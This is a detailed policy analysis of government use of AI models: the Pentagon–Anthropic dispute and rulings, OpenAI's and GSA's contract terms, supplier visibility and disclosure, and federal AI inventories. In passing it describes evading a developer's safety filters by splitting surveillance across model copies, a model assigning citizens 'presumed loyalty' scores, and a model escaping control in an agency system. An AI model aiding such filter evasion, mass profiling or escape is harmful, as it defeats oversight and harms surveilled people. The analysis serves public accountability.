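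The February wording added little to existing law. In the contract, "these authorities" referred to the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. If they allowed a kind of monitoring, the Pentagon could argue that the contract allowed it too. The weapons clause has the same weakness, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, points out that the main Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment and that the Pentagon can rewrite it.

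### Why lawful surveillance can include purchased data

US law mostly restricts how the government obtains data about Americans and does less to restrict how it uses that data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for historical location records that investigators demanded from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it did not need a warrant to buy similar data from brokers. Understanding AI cites a 2021 report that the agency's analysts had bought databases of Americans' smartphone locations.

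Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. The agency's purchases of such data suggest it disagreed. An OpenAI spokesperson was more careful, telling Axios that the military can use public information only for authorised national security missions and under privacy limits. A mission such as finding foreign agents could still justify searching records about millions of people who are not suspects.

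Agencies can also hold Americans' messages that they collected while targeting foreigners. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government regards this as incidental collection and may then search the messages for particular people. Astral Codex Ten warns that a model could read every message in a large database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and it found nothing in the February excerpts to prevent this. Its claim that agencies can do whatever they want with most purchased data goes too far, because executive branch rules limit how intelligence agencies handle information about Americans, though the executive can change many of those rules without Congress.

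### How far the March amendment went

The amendment addressed the most obvious gap by naming "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On a natural reading, it bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to deliberately track Americans with data from brokers. This is close to what the Pentagon had refused to promise Anthropic a few days earlier.

The qualifications may explain why it agreed. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to "intentionally" and "deliberate" because the government has long described its mass collection of Americans' communications as incidental. The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could also mean that lawful surveillance is acceptable. Even without these words, the Pentagon might argue that looking for patterns in a database of millions of people is not "tracking" any of them. The clause protects only "U.S. persons or nationals".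 In surveillance law, a US person is generally a citizen or permanent resident, so people on temporary visas or without legal status are probably not protected.

OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI published do not include that promise, so it is unclear whether it is binding. The February clause on "intelligence activities" presumably still covers intelligence work elsewhere in the Pentagon, for instance by the staff of a military command. A later agreement with the NSA could have different terms, and OpenAI did not promise to publish it.

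OpenAI claims that its agreement also fixes the law as it stood at signing, so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. This is plausible for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by date. It is less convincing for surveillance, because the years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" identify the statutes, not a particular version, and Congress has amended both many times. The general permission refers only to "applicable law". Astral Codex Ten consulted a lawyer who doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

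In addition to contract wording, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. OpenAI's approach is better in principle, but Understanding AI doubts that it would stop a determined agency. The agency could split a surveillance programme among many copies of a model, so that no copy had enough information to identify it. An engineer who noticed and exposed the classified programme would risk their career and possibly prosecution.

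### What other companies accepted

Less is known about other suppliers' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had ever raised the same concerns. Understanding AI describes xAI's agreement as putting few restrictions on military use. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, the contract included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful decisions. Such a statement is weaker than a ban, especially if the supplier also gives up any right to object.

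Government policy has since moved further against supplier control. In June 2026, NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, told agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system they depended on, or materially modify it without their approval. The provision, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, allows agencies to do this through contract clauses "or other means". It seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety filters. The General Services Administration has its own AI clause for civilian purchases.

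### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin held that the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors all violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by penalising the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon justified the designation solely with a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that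 Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based partly on the company's statements to the press.

The Pentagon's conduct also undermined its case. A few days before the designation, it had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

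Lin found that Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond section 3252, which lets him exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems but not cut off its other business. Anthropic lost a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

The ruling gives suppliers only limited help in negotiating restrictions, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. A supplier can therefore lose a contract for insisting on a limit, although the government must not also punish it unlawfully.

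### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They applied the 2018 act, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252 does.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch for Claude. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

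The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments:

- **Less drastic measures.** The Pentagon could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor.
- **Notice.** Any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the company later received the supporting documents, responded to them and lost. The urgency justified hearing from it afterwards.
- **Free speech.** Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

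Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as requiring deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. On that reading, the word does not cover a contractor that openly enforces a restriction. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

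Her warning is hard to dismiss because every AI developer shapes its models through training. If motive is irrelevant, the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any supplier that insists on a limit. The majority's best answer is that the act leaves such judgments to the defence secretary, who has to plan for the possibility that a model will refuse a task during an operation.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. The rulings conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to a failed negotiation. This difference may be partly because Lin was also reviewing the openly hostile orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media.

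### The position in December 2026

| Measure | Court's decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Unlawful (Lin) | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Unlawful (Lin) | Blocked |
| Designation under section 3252 | Unlawful (Lin) | Set aside |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 2–1) | In force |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive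 in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems.

### Who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable?

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority, since voters elect the president and Congress but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. The argument applies whatever the limits are. People who approve of Anthropic's two restrictions might object if another supplier refused to let regulators use its model to investigate monopolies.

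There is little evidence that Anthropic tried to control operations. The Pentagon pointed to an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Anthropic says its restrictions cover broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military.

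Michael also made a more troubling claim, that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If so, a company executive could have had to make an operational decision during a mission. A limit without case-by-case exceptions avoids this problem but is less flexible in an emergency.

History gives some support to Amodei's argument that the law lags behind AI. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The government had persuaded a secret court that everyone's records were relevant to terrorism investigations. Understanding AI notes that the laws listed in OpenAI's agreement were all in force at the time. Congress later ended the programme, so the law can catch up, but in that case it did so only after a leak.

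Limits set by a supplier are a poor substitute for legislation because they bind only that company's customers. OpenAI had a deal ready on the day Anthropic lost its own, and free models that an agency can run itself are good enough for many surveillance tasks. Amodei has said that limiting domestic surveillance is Congress's job in the long run, so he and the Pentagon disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress acts.

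### Who can enforce a contract limit?

People under surveillance usually cannot enforce a contractual limit on how the government uses a model. They are not parties to the contract and are unlikely to know its terms. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let county health facilities sue drug makers under federal pricing agreements meant to benefit them. That decision depended partly on the statute behind the agreements, but someone an agency had profiled would probably face similar difficulties.

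The supplier can enforce the limit, but it risks heavy losses by doing so. OpenAI said it could terminate its agreement with the Pentagon if the Pentagon broke it. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, sees this as a paradox, because Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away. The government punished Anthropic for holding to its terms, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A supplier that discovers a breach now has a strong reason to settle the matter quietly.

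Contract terms can also change quickly and without public debate. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions before it demanded their removal. OpenAI strengthened its contract wording within days of public criticism. This suggests that publicity can lead to stronger terms, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could later weaken them in private.

In the test case, an all-lawful-uses term would allow the profiling wherever it is legal. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would not bind the immigration agency or the city police. If the developer had secured wording like the March amendment, profiling citizens and permanent residents would probably breach it in both versions of the test case. That wording would probably not protect other immigrants, who are the federal agency's most likely targets. Both customers buy from an integrator, so the wording would bind them only if the integrator's contract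 repeated it.

### What the public learned from the dispute

OpenAI published parts of its contract because people doubted its account of the deal. But it chose which parts to publish, and the public still can't check whether the unpublished clauses weaken them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the original agreement "opportunistic and sloppy", according to EFF.

Anthropic's published exceptions still banned malicious cyber operations in December 2025, but the court record from the litigation shows that the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Agencies' messages in the record about cutting off Claude after Trump's order show that it had been available at the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies. The record also shows that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version,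 which refused some of the agency's prompts.

None of this information came from a transparency report or safety framework. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's term in private, the two restrictions would have disappeared and the public might never have known they existed.

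## What a supplier can see and may disclose of a government customer's use

A law could require developers to report how governments use their models, so that the public doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to find out. A developer could comply only if it knew how its government customers were using its models and was free to disclose it. Many developers know little about an agency's use, and those that know more have often agreed to keep it confidential.

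### What a developer can observe

A developer sees the most when an agency uses the developer's own service. Prompts and answers pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter them automatically, store them and have staff read what the filters flag. This access let OpenAI describe the Chinese surveillance projects in its threat reports. Business customers can often negotiate shorter storage or none, which leaves the developer with only what its filters catch at the time.

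This information is harder to interpret when a customer uses the model through an integrator. The account belongs to the integrator, so the developer may see a prompt full of licence-plate records without knowing whether it came from a police force, an insurer or a car repossession firm.

A developer usually cannot see the prompts that customers send to its models through a cloud host. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, developers cannot see customers' prompts or the models' responses because Amazon runs copies of the models in accounts that the developers cannot access. Amazon has asked new users of Anthropic's models to describe their intended use. If Amazon passes that description on, Anthropic learns a little about the customer, but the customer could be an integrator that describes its product once and then sells it to twenty agencies.

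| How the agency gets the model | Prompts and answers | Volume of use | Customer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service, direct contract | Yes, within limits set by the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own service, through an integrator | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, but perhaps not for each agency | Often only the integrator's |
| Cloud host | Normally no | Probably totals for billing | Only if the host or integrator passes it on |
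| Classified network | No for Anthropic, at least partly for OpenAI | Unclear | Yes, if the developer negotiated the contract |
| Weights on the agency's own machines | No | No | Only if the agency bought a licence or support |

Volume alone is weak evidence of what a customer is doing. Reading the 10 million files in the earlier calculation would take 20 billion tokens, which a developer or host would notice on a bill, but a bank reviewing its old loan files could use just as many.

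The two companies with the best-known Pentagon contracts describe different arrangements for classified networks. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court in March 2026 that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude. Judge Lin's later finding that Anthropic has no access to deployed models is consistent with that account. So is the Pentagon's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about one operation, since Anthropic would have had less need to ask if it could read the prompts.

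OpenAI says that its safety filters and cleared staff let it check whether the Pentagon is respecting the contract's limits. If so, it must be able to see at least what the filters flag. It has not published how much its staff can read, or whether they can look at anything the filters let through.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may see nothing of a government customer's use. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia told the government such a developer might never receive or process government data. Some AI companies may not even know that their models support a federal contract, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

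A developer can also learn about a use by asking. Anthropic vets an agency before granting it an exception to the usage policy, so it presumably learns how the agency plans to use the model, though the agency may later use it differently.

### How Microsoft learned what Unit 8200 was storing

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a military customer without reading the customer's data. On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, who described a system meant to take in up to a million calls an hour from Gaza and the West Bank.

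Microsoft announced in May 2025 that a first review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

The law firm Covington & Burling oversaw a second review, prompted by the newspaper's report. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. They did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

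On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, saying that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept other services, such as cybersecurity. According to *The Guardian*, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report.

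Microsoft could confirm an allegation from its records, but it had not discovered the problem from them. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. If Microsoft had reported only what its managers say they knew, a duty to report surveillance would have produced nothing before August. But some employees knew enough to talk to journalists, so a duty to investigate and ask staff might have worked better.

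Microsoft was also free to publish what it found. The federal government has since written a contract clause that makes publishing such findings much harder for companies that supply American agencies.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the federal government buys goods and services. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, became mandatory for new solicitations on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its procurement rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

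GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. An integrator whose product uses a model for one small task, such as extracting addresses, might argue that the model is not a material feature.

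The clause also does not cover many purchases. GSA's deviations apply to procurements by its own contracting offices (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The clause covers an agency that orders from a GSA contract, but not one that signs its own contract outside GSA. GSA's contracting officers can add the clause to older contracts but do not have to.

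### Did the all-lawful-uses licence survive?

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared on 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It would have added a term to GSA's AI contracts giving the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain the model.

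In its second draft, published on 17 June, GSA limited the licence to the contract's purposes and scope, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also removed the ban on refusals, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Neither Wiley's October alert nor Will's article on the final clause reports that GSA restored the March terms, so the final clause apparently does not include the all-lawful-uses licence.

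| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's purposes and scope | March wording apparently not restored |
| Refusals under supplier's policies | Forbidden | Ban dropped | Ban apparently not restored |
| Companies covered besides the main contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
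| Government usage context | Mentioned but not defined | Explained through examples | Defined by a general test |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

The final clause overrides any contractor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, including terms that a user accepts with a click. A usage policy that bans surveillance would have conflicted with the March licence, but it does not obviously conflict with a licence limited to the contract's purposes, so the ban probably still applies unless the agency's own contract lifts it. An agency can separately ask for a term that allows all lawful uses, as the Pentagon does.

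### Notices to the government, and limits on looking

The clause gives the government a right to hear from its suppliers quickly:

- within 72 hours, if the contractor materially violates the clause;
- within seven days of identifying a material change to the model that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate;
- within five business days of learning that another company will retire the model the product runs on.

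Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear of it only after the model has changed. For surveillance, the larger omission is that neither the March draft nor the final clause, as described in published accounts, requires an agency to tell its supplier when it starts using a model for a new purpose.

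The clause also limits what suppliers can look at. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Contractors objected that they could not stop commercial AI companies from having staff review content (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, August 2026). The final clause lets cloud hosts and companies that provide support, security or maintenance see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The contractor must make available to the agency a summary of any access by human reviewers that the system records.

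A developer that wants to enforce a surveillance ban can argue that reading flagged prompts is part of providing a secure service, but the agency can answer that checking whether its officers obey the supplier's policy is not necessary to perform the contract. Who is right may depend on the wording of each order. The agency could also see from the access records that the developer's staff had read the prompts. When the contract ends, the supplier normally has to delete the government's data, including backups, which would remove evidence that a later investigation might need.

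### What "government usage context" protects

The most important term for disclosure is "government usage context". According to Wiley's alert on the final definition, a record qualifies if it exists because the government used the model under the contract and reveals how the government works. A record also qualifies if someone could reasonably draw a material inference from it about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Several harmless records can qualify together even if none would alone.

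The March draft treated logs and metadata as government property, except for technical data, such as token counts and processing times, that contained no government data or usage context. Suppliers could use government property only to perform the contract, to provide support under it, or for other purposes the contracting officer had authorised in writing. At a public session in July, some commenters wanted all system metadata and logs excluded, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the outputs it protects. If this exclusion works like the one in the March draft, a supplier can keep a token count for billing but cannot publish one that reveals what an agency is working on.

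The government has good reasons for this secrecy. If antitrust lawyers upload thousands of documents about one company, the supplier's records could show that the company is under investigation. A sudden rise in requests to translate one language could reveal a new intelligence priority. The supplier may also have its own interest in the information, because agencies that use AI models sometimes investigate the companies that make them. The March draft therefore prohibited suppliers from using government data to inform their business strategy.

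Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test at the July session. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that she thinks the new definition helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and discouraging companies from selling to the government. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT also called the final clause a significant improvement on the drafts. Privacy groups have reason to support limits on what suppliers do with agencies' files, because those files contain the personal data of people who never agreed to share it with an AI company.

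But the definition does not distinguish between an operational detail and the existence of a programme. Telling the public that an agency has profiled 10 million residents would not warn any particular suspect, yet it would reveal the agency's workload and methods. The definition has no public-interest test that might let a supplier disclose the programme while protecting individual investigations.

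In the Microsoft case, Smith's announcement relied partly on records of how much storage and which AI services a defence ministry had used. If the customer had been an American agency buying a language model under GSA's clause, similar records would probably have counted as government usage context, and publishing them might have breached the contract.

### Could a supplier obey both the clause and a reporting law?

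A supplier could obey both if the law required only facts that do not come from the government's use of the model. The agency's name and the price come from the purchase, so they are probably outside the definition. The intended use an agency described before signing might also be outside it, though other confidentiality terms could protect it. Each agency's monthly usage, or a description based on its prompts, would often fall within the definition. Totals for many customers might avoid the problem because they would not show what each agency does.

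The March draft gave the supplier no exception for disclosures that another law required, but it allowed any use that the contracting officer had authorised in writing. If a state law required the supplier to disclose protected records, the supplier could therefore ask the officer for permission. The draft did let the government disclose a supplier's confidential documents where specific legal requirements applied.

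If the government refused permission, a court would have to decide which obligation prevailed. A private company ordinarily cannot escape a state law by signing a contract that forbids it to comply, but federal procurement is sometimes an exception. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that state liability law must sometimes give way when it conflicts with federal decisions about the design of military equipment. The government could make a similar argument about its usage records.

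The state could answer that GSA's clause is not yet a formal regulation. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that agency disclosure rules issued without the required notice and comment lacked the force of law. GSA took comments on two drafts, but formal rulemaking is still to come. Palantir has also argued that GSA lacks authority to make a government-wide rule. An act of Congress requiring disclosure would avoid most of these questions, since a contract clause cannot override a federal statute.

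The frontier laws could already conflict with a government customer's confidentiality terms. If a model in a federal agency's system escapes control and injures someone, the developer must report the incident to the state, even though the records of it come from the government's use of the model. California's exception for conflicting federal contracts could excuse the developer only if the confidentiality term were in the developer's own contract with the agency. New York and Illinois have no such exception, so the developer would have to keep its report general enough to protect the agency or argue that federal law excuses it from reporting.

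### Classification and other secrecy rules

Classified work adds criminal penalties. Anyone who knowingly discloses classified information about communications intelligence can face up to 10 years in prison. A company with a security clearance needs the government's approval before it publishes unclassified information about a classified contract. Many Pentagon contracts contain a similar rule even when none of the work is classified.

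Under these rules, OpenAI's cleared engineers could discover a surveillance programme and be unable to tell colleagues without clearance, possibly including those who prepare the company's public documents. The state frontier laws accommodate this by allowing redactions for national security, and a law on government use would probably need to do the same.

Employees can report some misconduct despite secrecy. A federal statute, section 4712 of Title 41, protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who give Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking or an abuse of authority connected with a federal contract. The statute does not protect disclosures to the press, and it excludes work for intelligence agencies, where separate rules apply. An employee who reports surveillance this way may start an investigation that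 the public does not hear about.

In the federal version of the test case, the developer sells through a cloud host and probably sees no prompts. If the agency bought the product through GSA, the clause would bind the integrator and the host, which handle the data. It would probably not bind a developer that handles no data, but that developer would have little to disclose. In the city version, the clause might still apply, because cities can buy technology through some GSA contracts and the March draft defined "Government" broadly enough to include them. If the city bought the product another way, its own contract would determine what the suppliers could disclose.

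## What agencies must disclose themselves

An agency knows how it uses a model even when its suppliers don't, and contract terms that prevent suppliers from disclosing that use still allow the agency to disclose it. The agency's own publications are therefore the first place to look for a government use of AI. A federal agency usually has to publish an AI inventory and privacy documents, and must answer requests for records. A city police force may have to get each surveillance tool approved by a public vote, or it may have to publish almost nothing.

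### Federal use case inventories

Federal agencies must inventory their AI uses every year under an executive order of December 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 and a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The act's requirement lasts only five years, so it will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is better known by its number, M-25-21. Agencies still work under it. For example, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the Office of Personnel Management, applies it to hiring tools.

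OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to list each AI use, from planning to retirement, whether it built the AI or bought it. Each entry includes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, start date and vendor, and whether it handles personal information. But the form has no field for the model or the company that trained it, so an agency can complete it without disclosing either. The form covers the data used to train or test the model, but not the records the agency feeds into it.

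The public list omits some uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories. Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system, broadly one that is classified or serves military or intelligence operations. Agencies can also withhold a use that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would exempt from disclosure. OMB forbids them to do this to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and they must still publish whatever details they can. The inventory's *Glossary* quotes a looser description from DHS, which says its list covers "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses.

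Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as summarising long reports or searching the agency's own information, collectively unless the use is high-impact. If an officer pastes a person's case file into a general chatbot for a summary, that use might appear only in a single line about summaries.

Agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases in their 2025 inventories, which they began publishing in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Percentages in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) imply that about 240 of these come from DHS and 315 from the Justice Department. Of these, 86 at DHS and 170 at Justice are for law enforcement. Of the 86 DHS entries, 49 belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and 29 to ICE, MeriTalk reported.

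These totals are a poor measure of how much AI agencies use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year, and it told FedScoop this was mostly because it had started listing research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

### High-impact uses and how agencies avoid the label

M-25-21 requires safeguards only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, safety or certain other interests. It presumes that several kinds of surveillance qualify when law enforcement relies on them in this way, including monitoring social media, tracking people's locations, following vehicles over time and assessing individuals' risk. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

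Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the AI, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people an appeal and take public feedback. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI. The public sees little of this work because the inventory mostly records, in multiple-choice answers, whether a test or assessment exists, and does not include the results.

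A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Waivers were rare when the compliance deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives one example, a Los Alamos National Laboratory document search tool that the Energy Department had not rated as high-impact.

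Agencies need fewer waivers because they can often avoid the high-impact label. The 2025 inventories contain 445 high-impact entries, about 12% of the total, and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. Brookings found that nine of the Justice Department's law enforcement uses lost their stricter classification between 2024 and 2025.

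Some of these changes may be correct, but the test is open to dispute. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it is hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. A test of whether AI is part of the process would suit surveillance better, because officers usually combine a model's output with other information before they act.

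Limited pilots are also exempt from the safeguards, provided that the chief AI officer approves them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable.

### An immigration enforcement entry, field by field

ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses to generate enforcement leads, is the documented tool most similar to the test case. The table compares its entry in the DHS inventory, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, with *Mobile Fortify*, the entry for ICE's app for identifying people by face or fingerprint. Both entries predate DHS's July 2026 inventory update.

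| Question | ELITE | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does it use? | Unnamed commercial language models | Not named; refers readers to a CBP entry |
| Who trained the model? | Not stated | Not stated, though NEC is CBP's vendor |
| Who sold the product? | Palantir | CBP provides it, using NEC's technology |
| Which data does it process? | Rap sheets, warrants, ICE's enforcement database and unnamed other sources | Faces, fingerprints, identity documents and government biometric records |
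| Is it high-impact? | Presumed so, but ruled out | Yes |
| Which tests and safeguards are complete? | No answers shown | None; all "in-progress" |
| When did use begin? | 7 June 2025 | 20 May 2025 |

DHS ruled out a high-impact rating for ELITE because the AI only extracts addresses, which officers then check. The officers' review alone would not rule out that rating, since under M-25-21 AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. DHS's stronger argument is that an address is a minor input to the decision to arrest someone.

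But DHS's account covers only part of the tool. M-25-21 applies only to the functions that rely on AI. If ordinary software draws ELITE's map of potential targets and calculates its confidence scores, DHS can leave both out of the entry. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes ICE using the complete tool to identify targets and direct its operations. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that agents can use data from the Department of Health and Human Services to pick neighbourhoods to raid, a source the entry does not name. The entry and the press reports can both be accurate, so readers should not assume that an entry describes the whole product.

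ICE had been using Mobile Fortify for about eight months when it published the January entry with every safeguard unfinished. ICE could do this because agencies had until April to document compliance. According to Tech Policy Press, 404 Media documented a case in which the app misidentified a woman twice during one raid.

The disclosure for ICE's tool for sorting tips from the public has the same gap as the one for ELITE. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* names Palantir as the vendor but does not name the language model that summarises each tip and recommends a category. DHS rates the tool as not high-impact.

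### How complete are the inventories?

Outside checks have repeatedly found omissions. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

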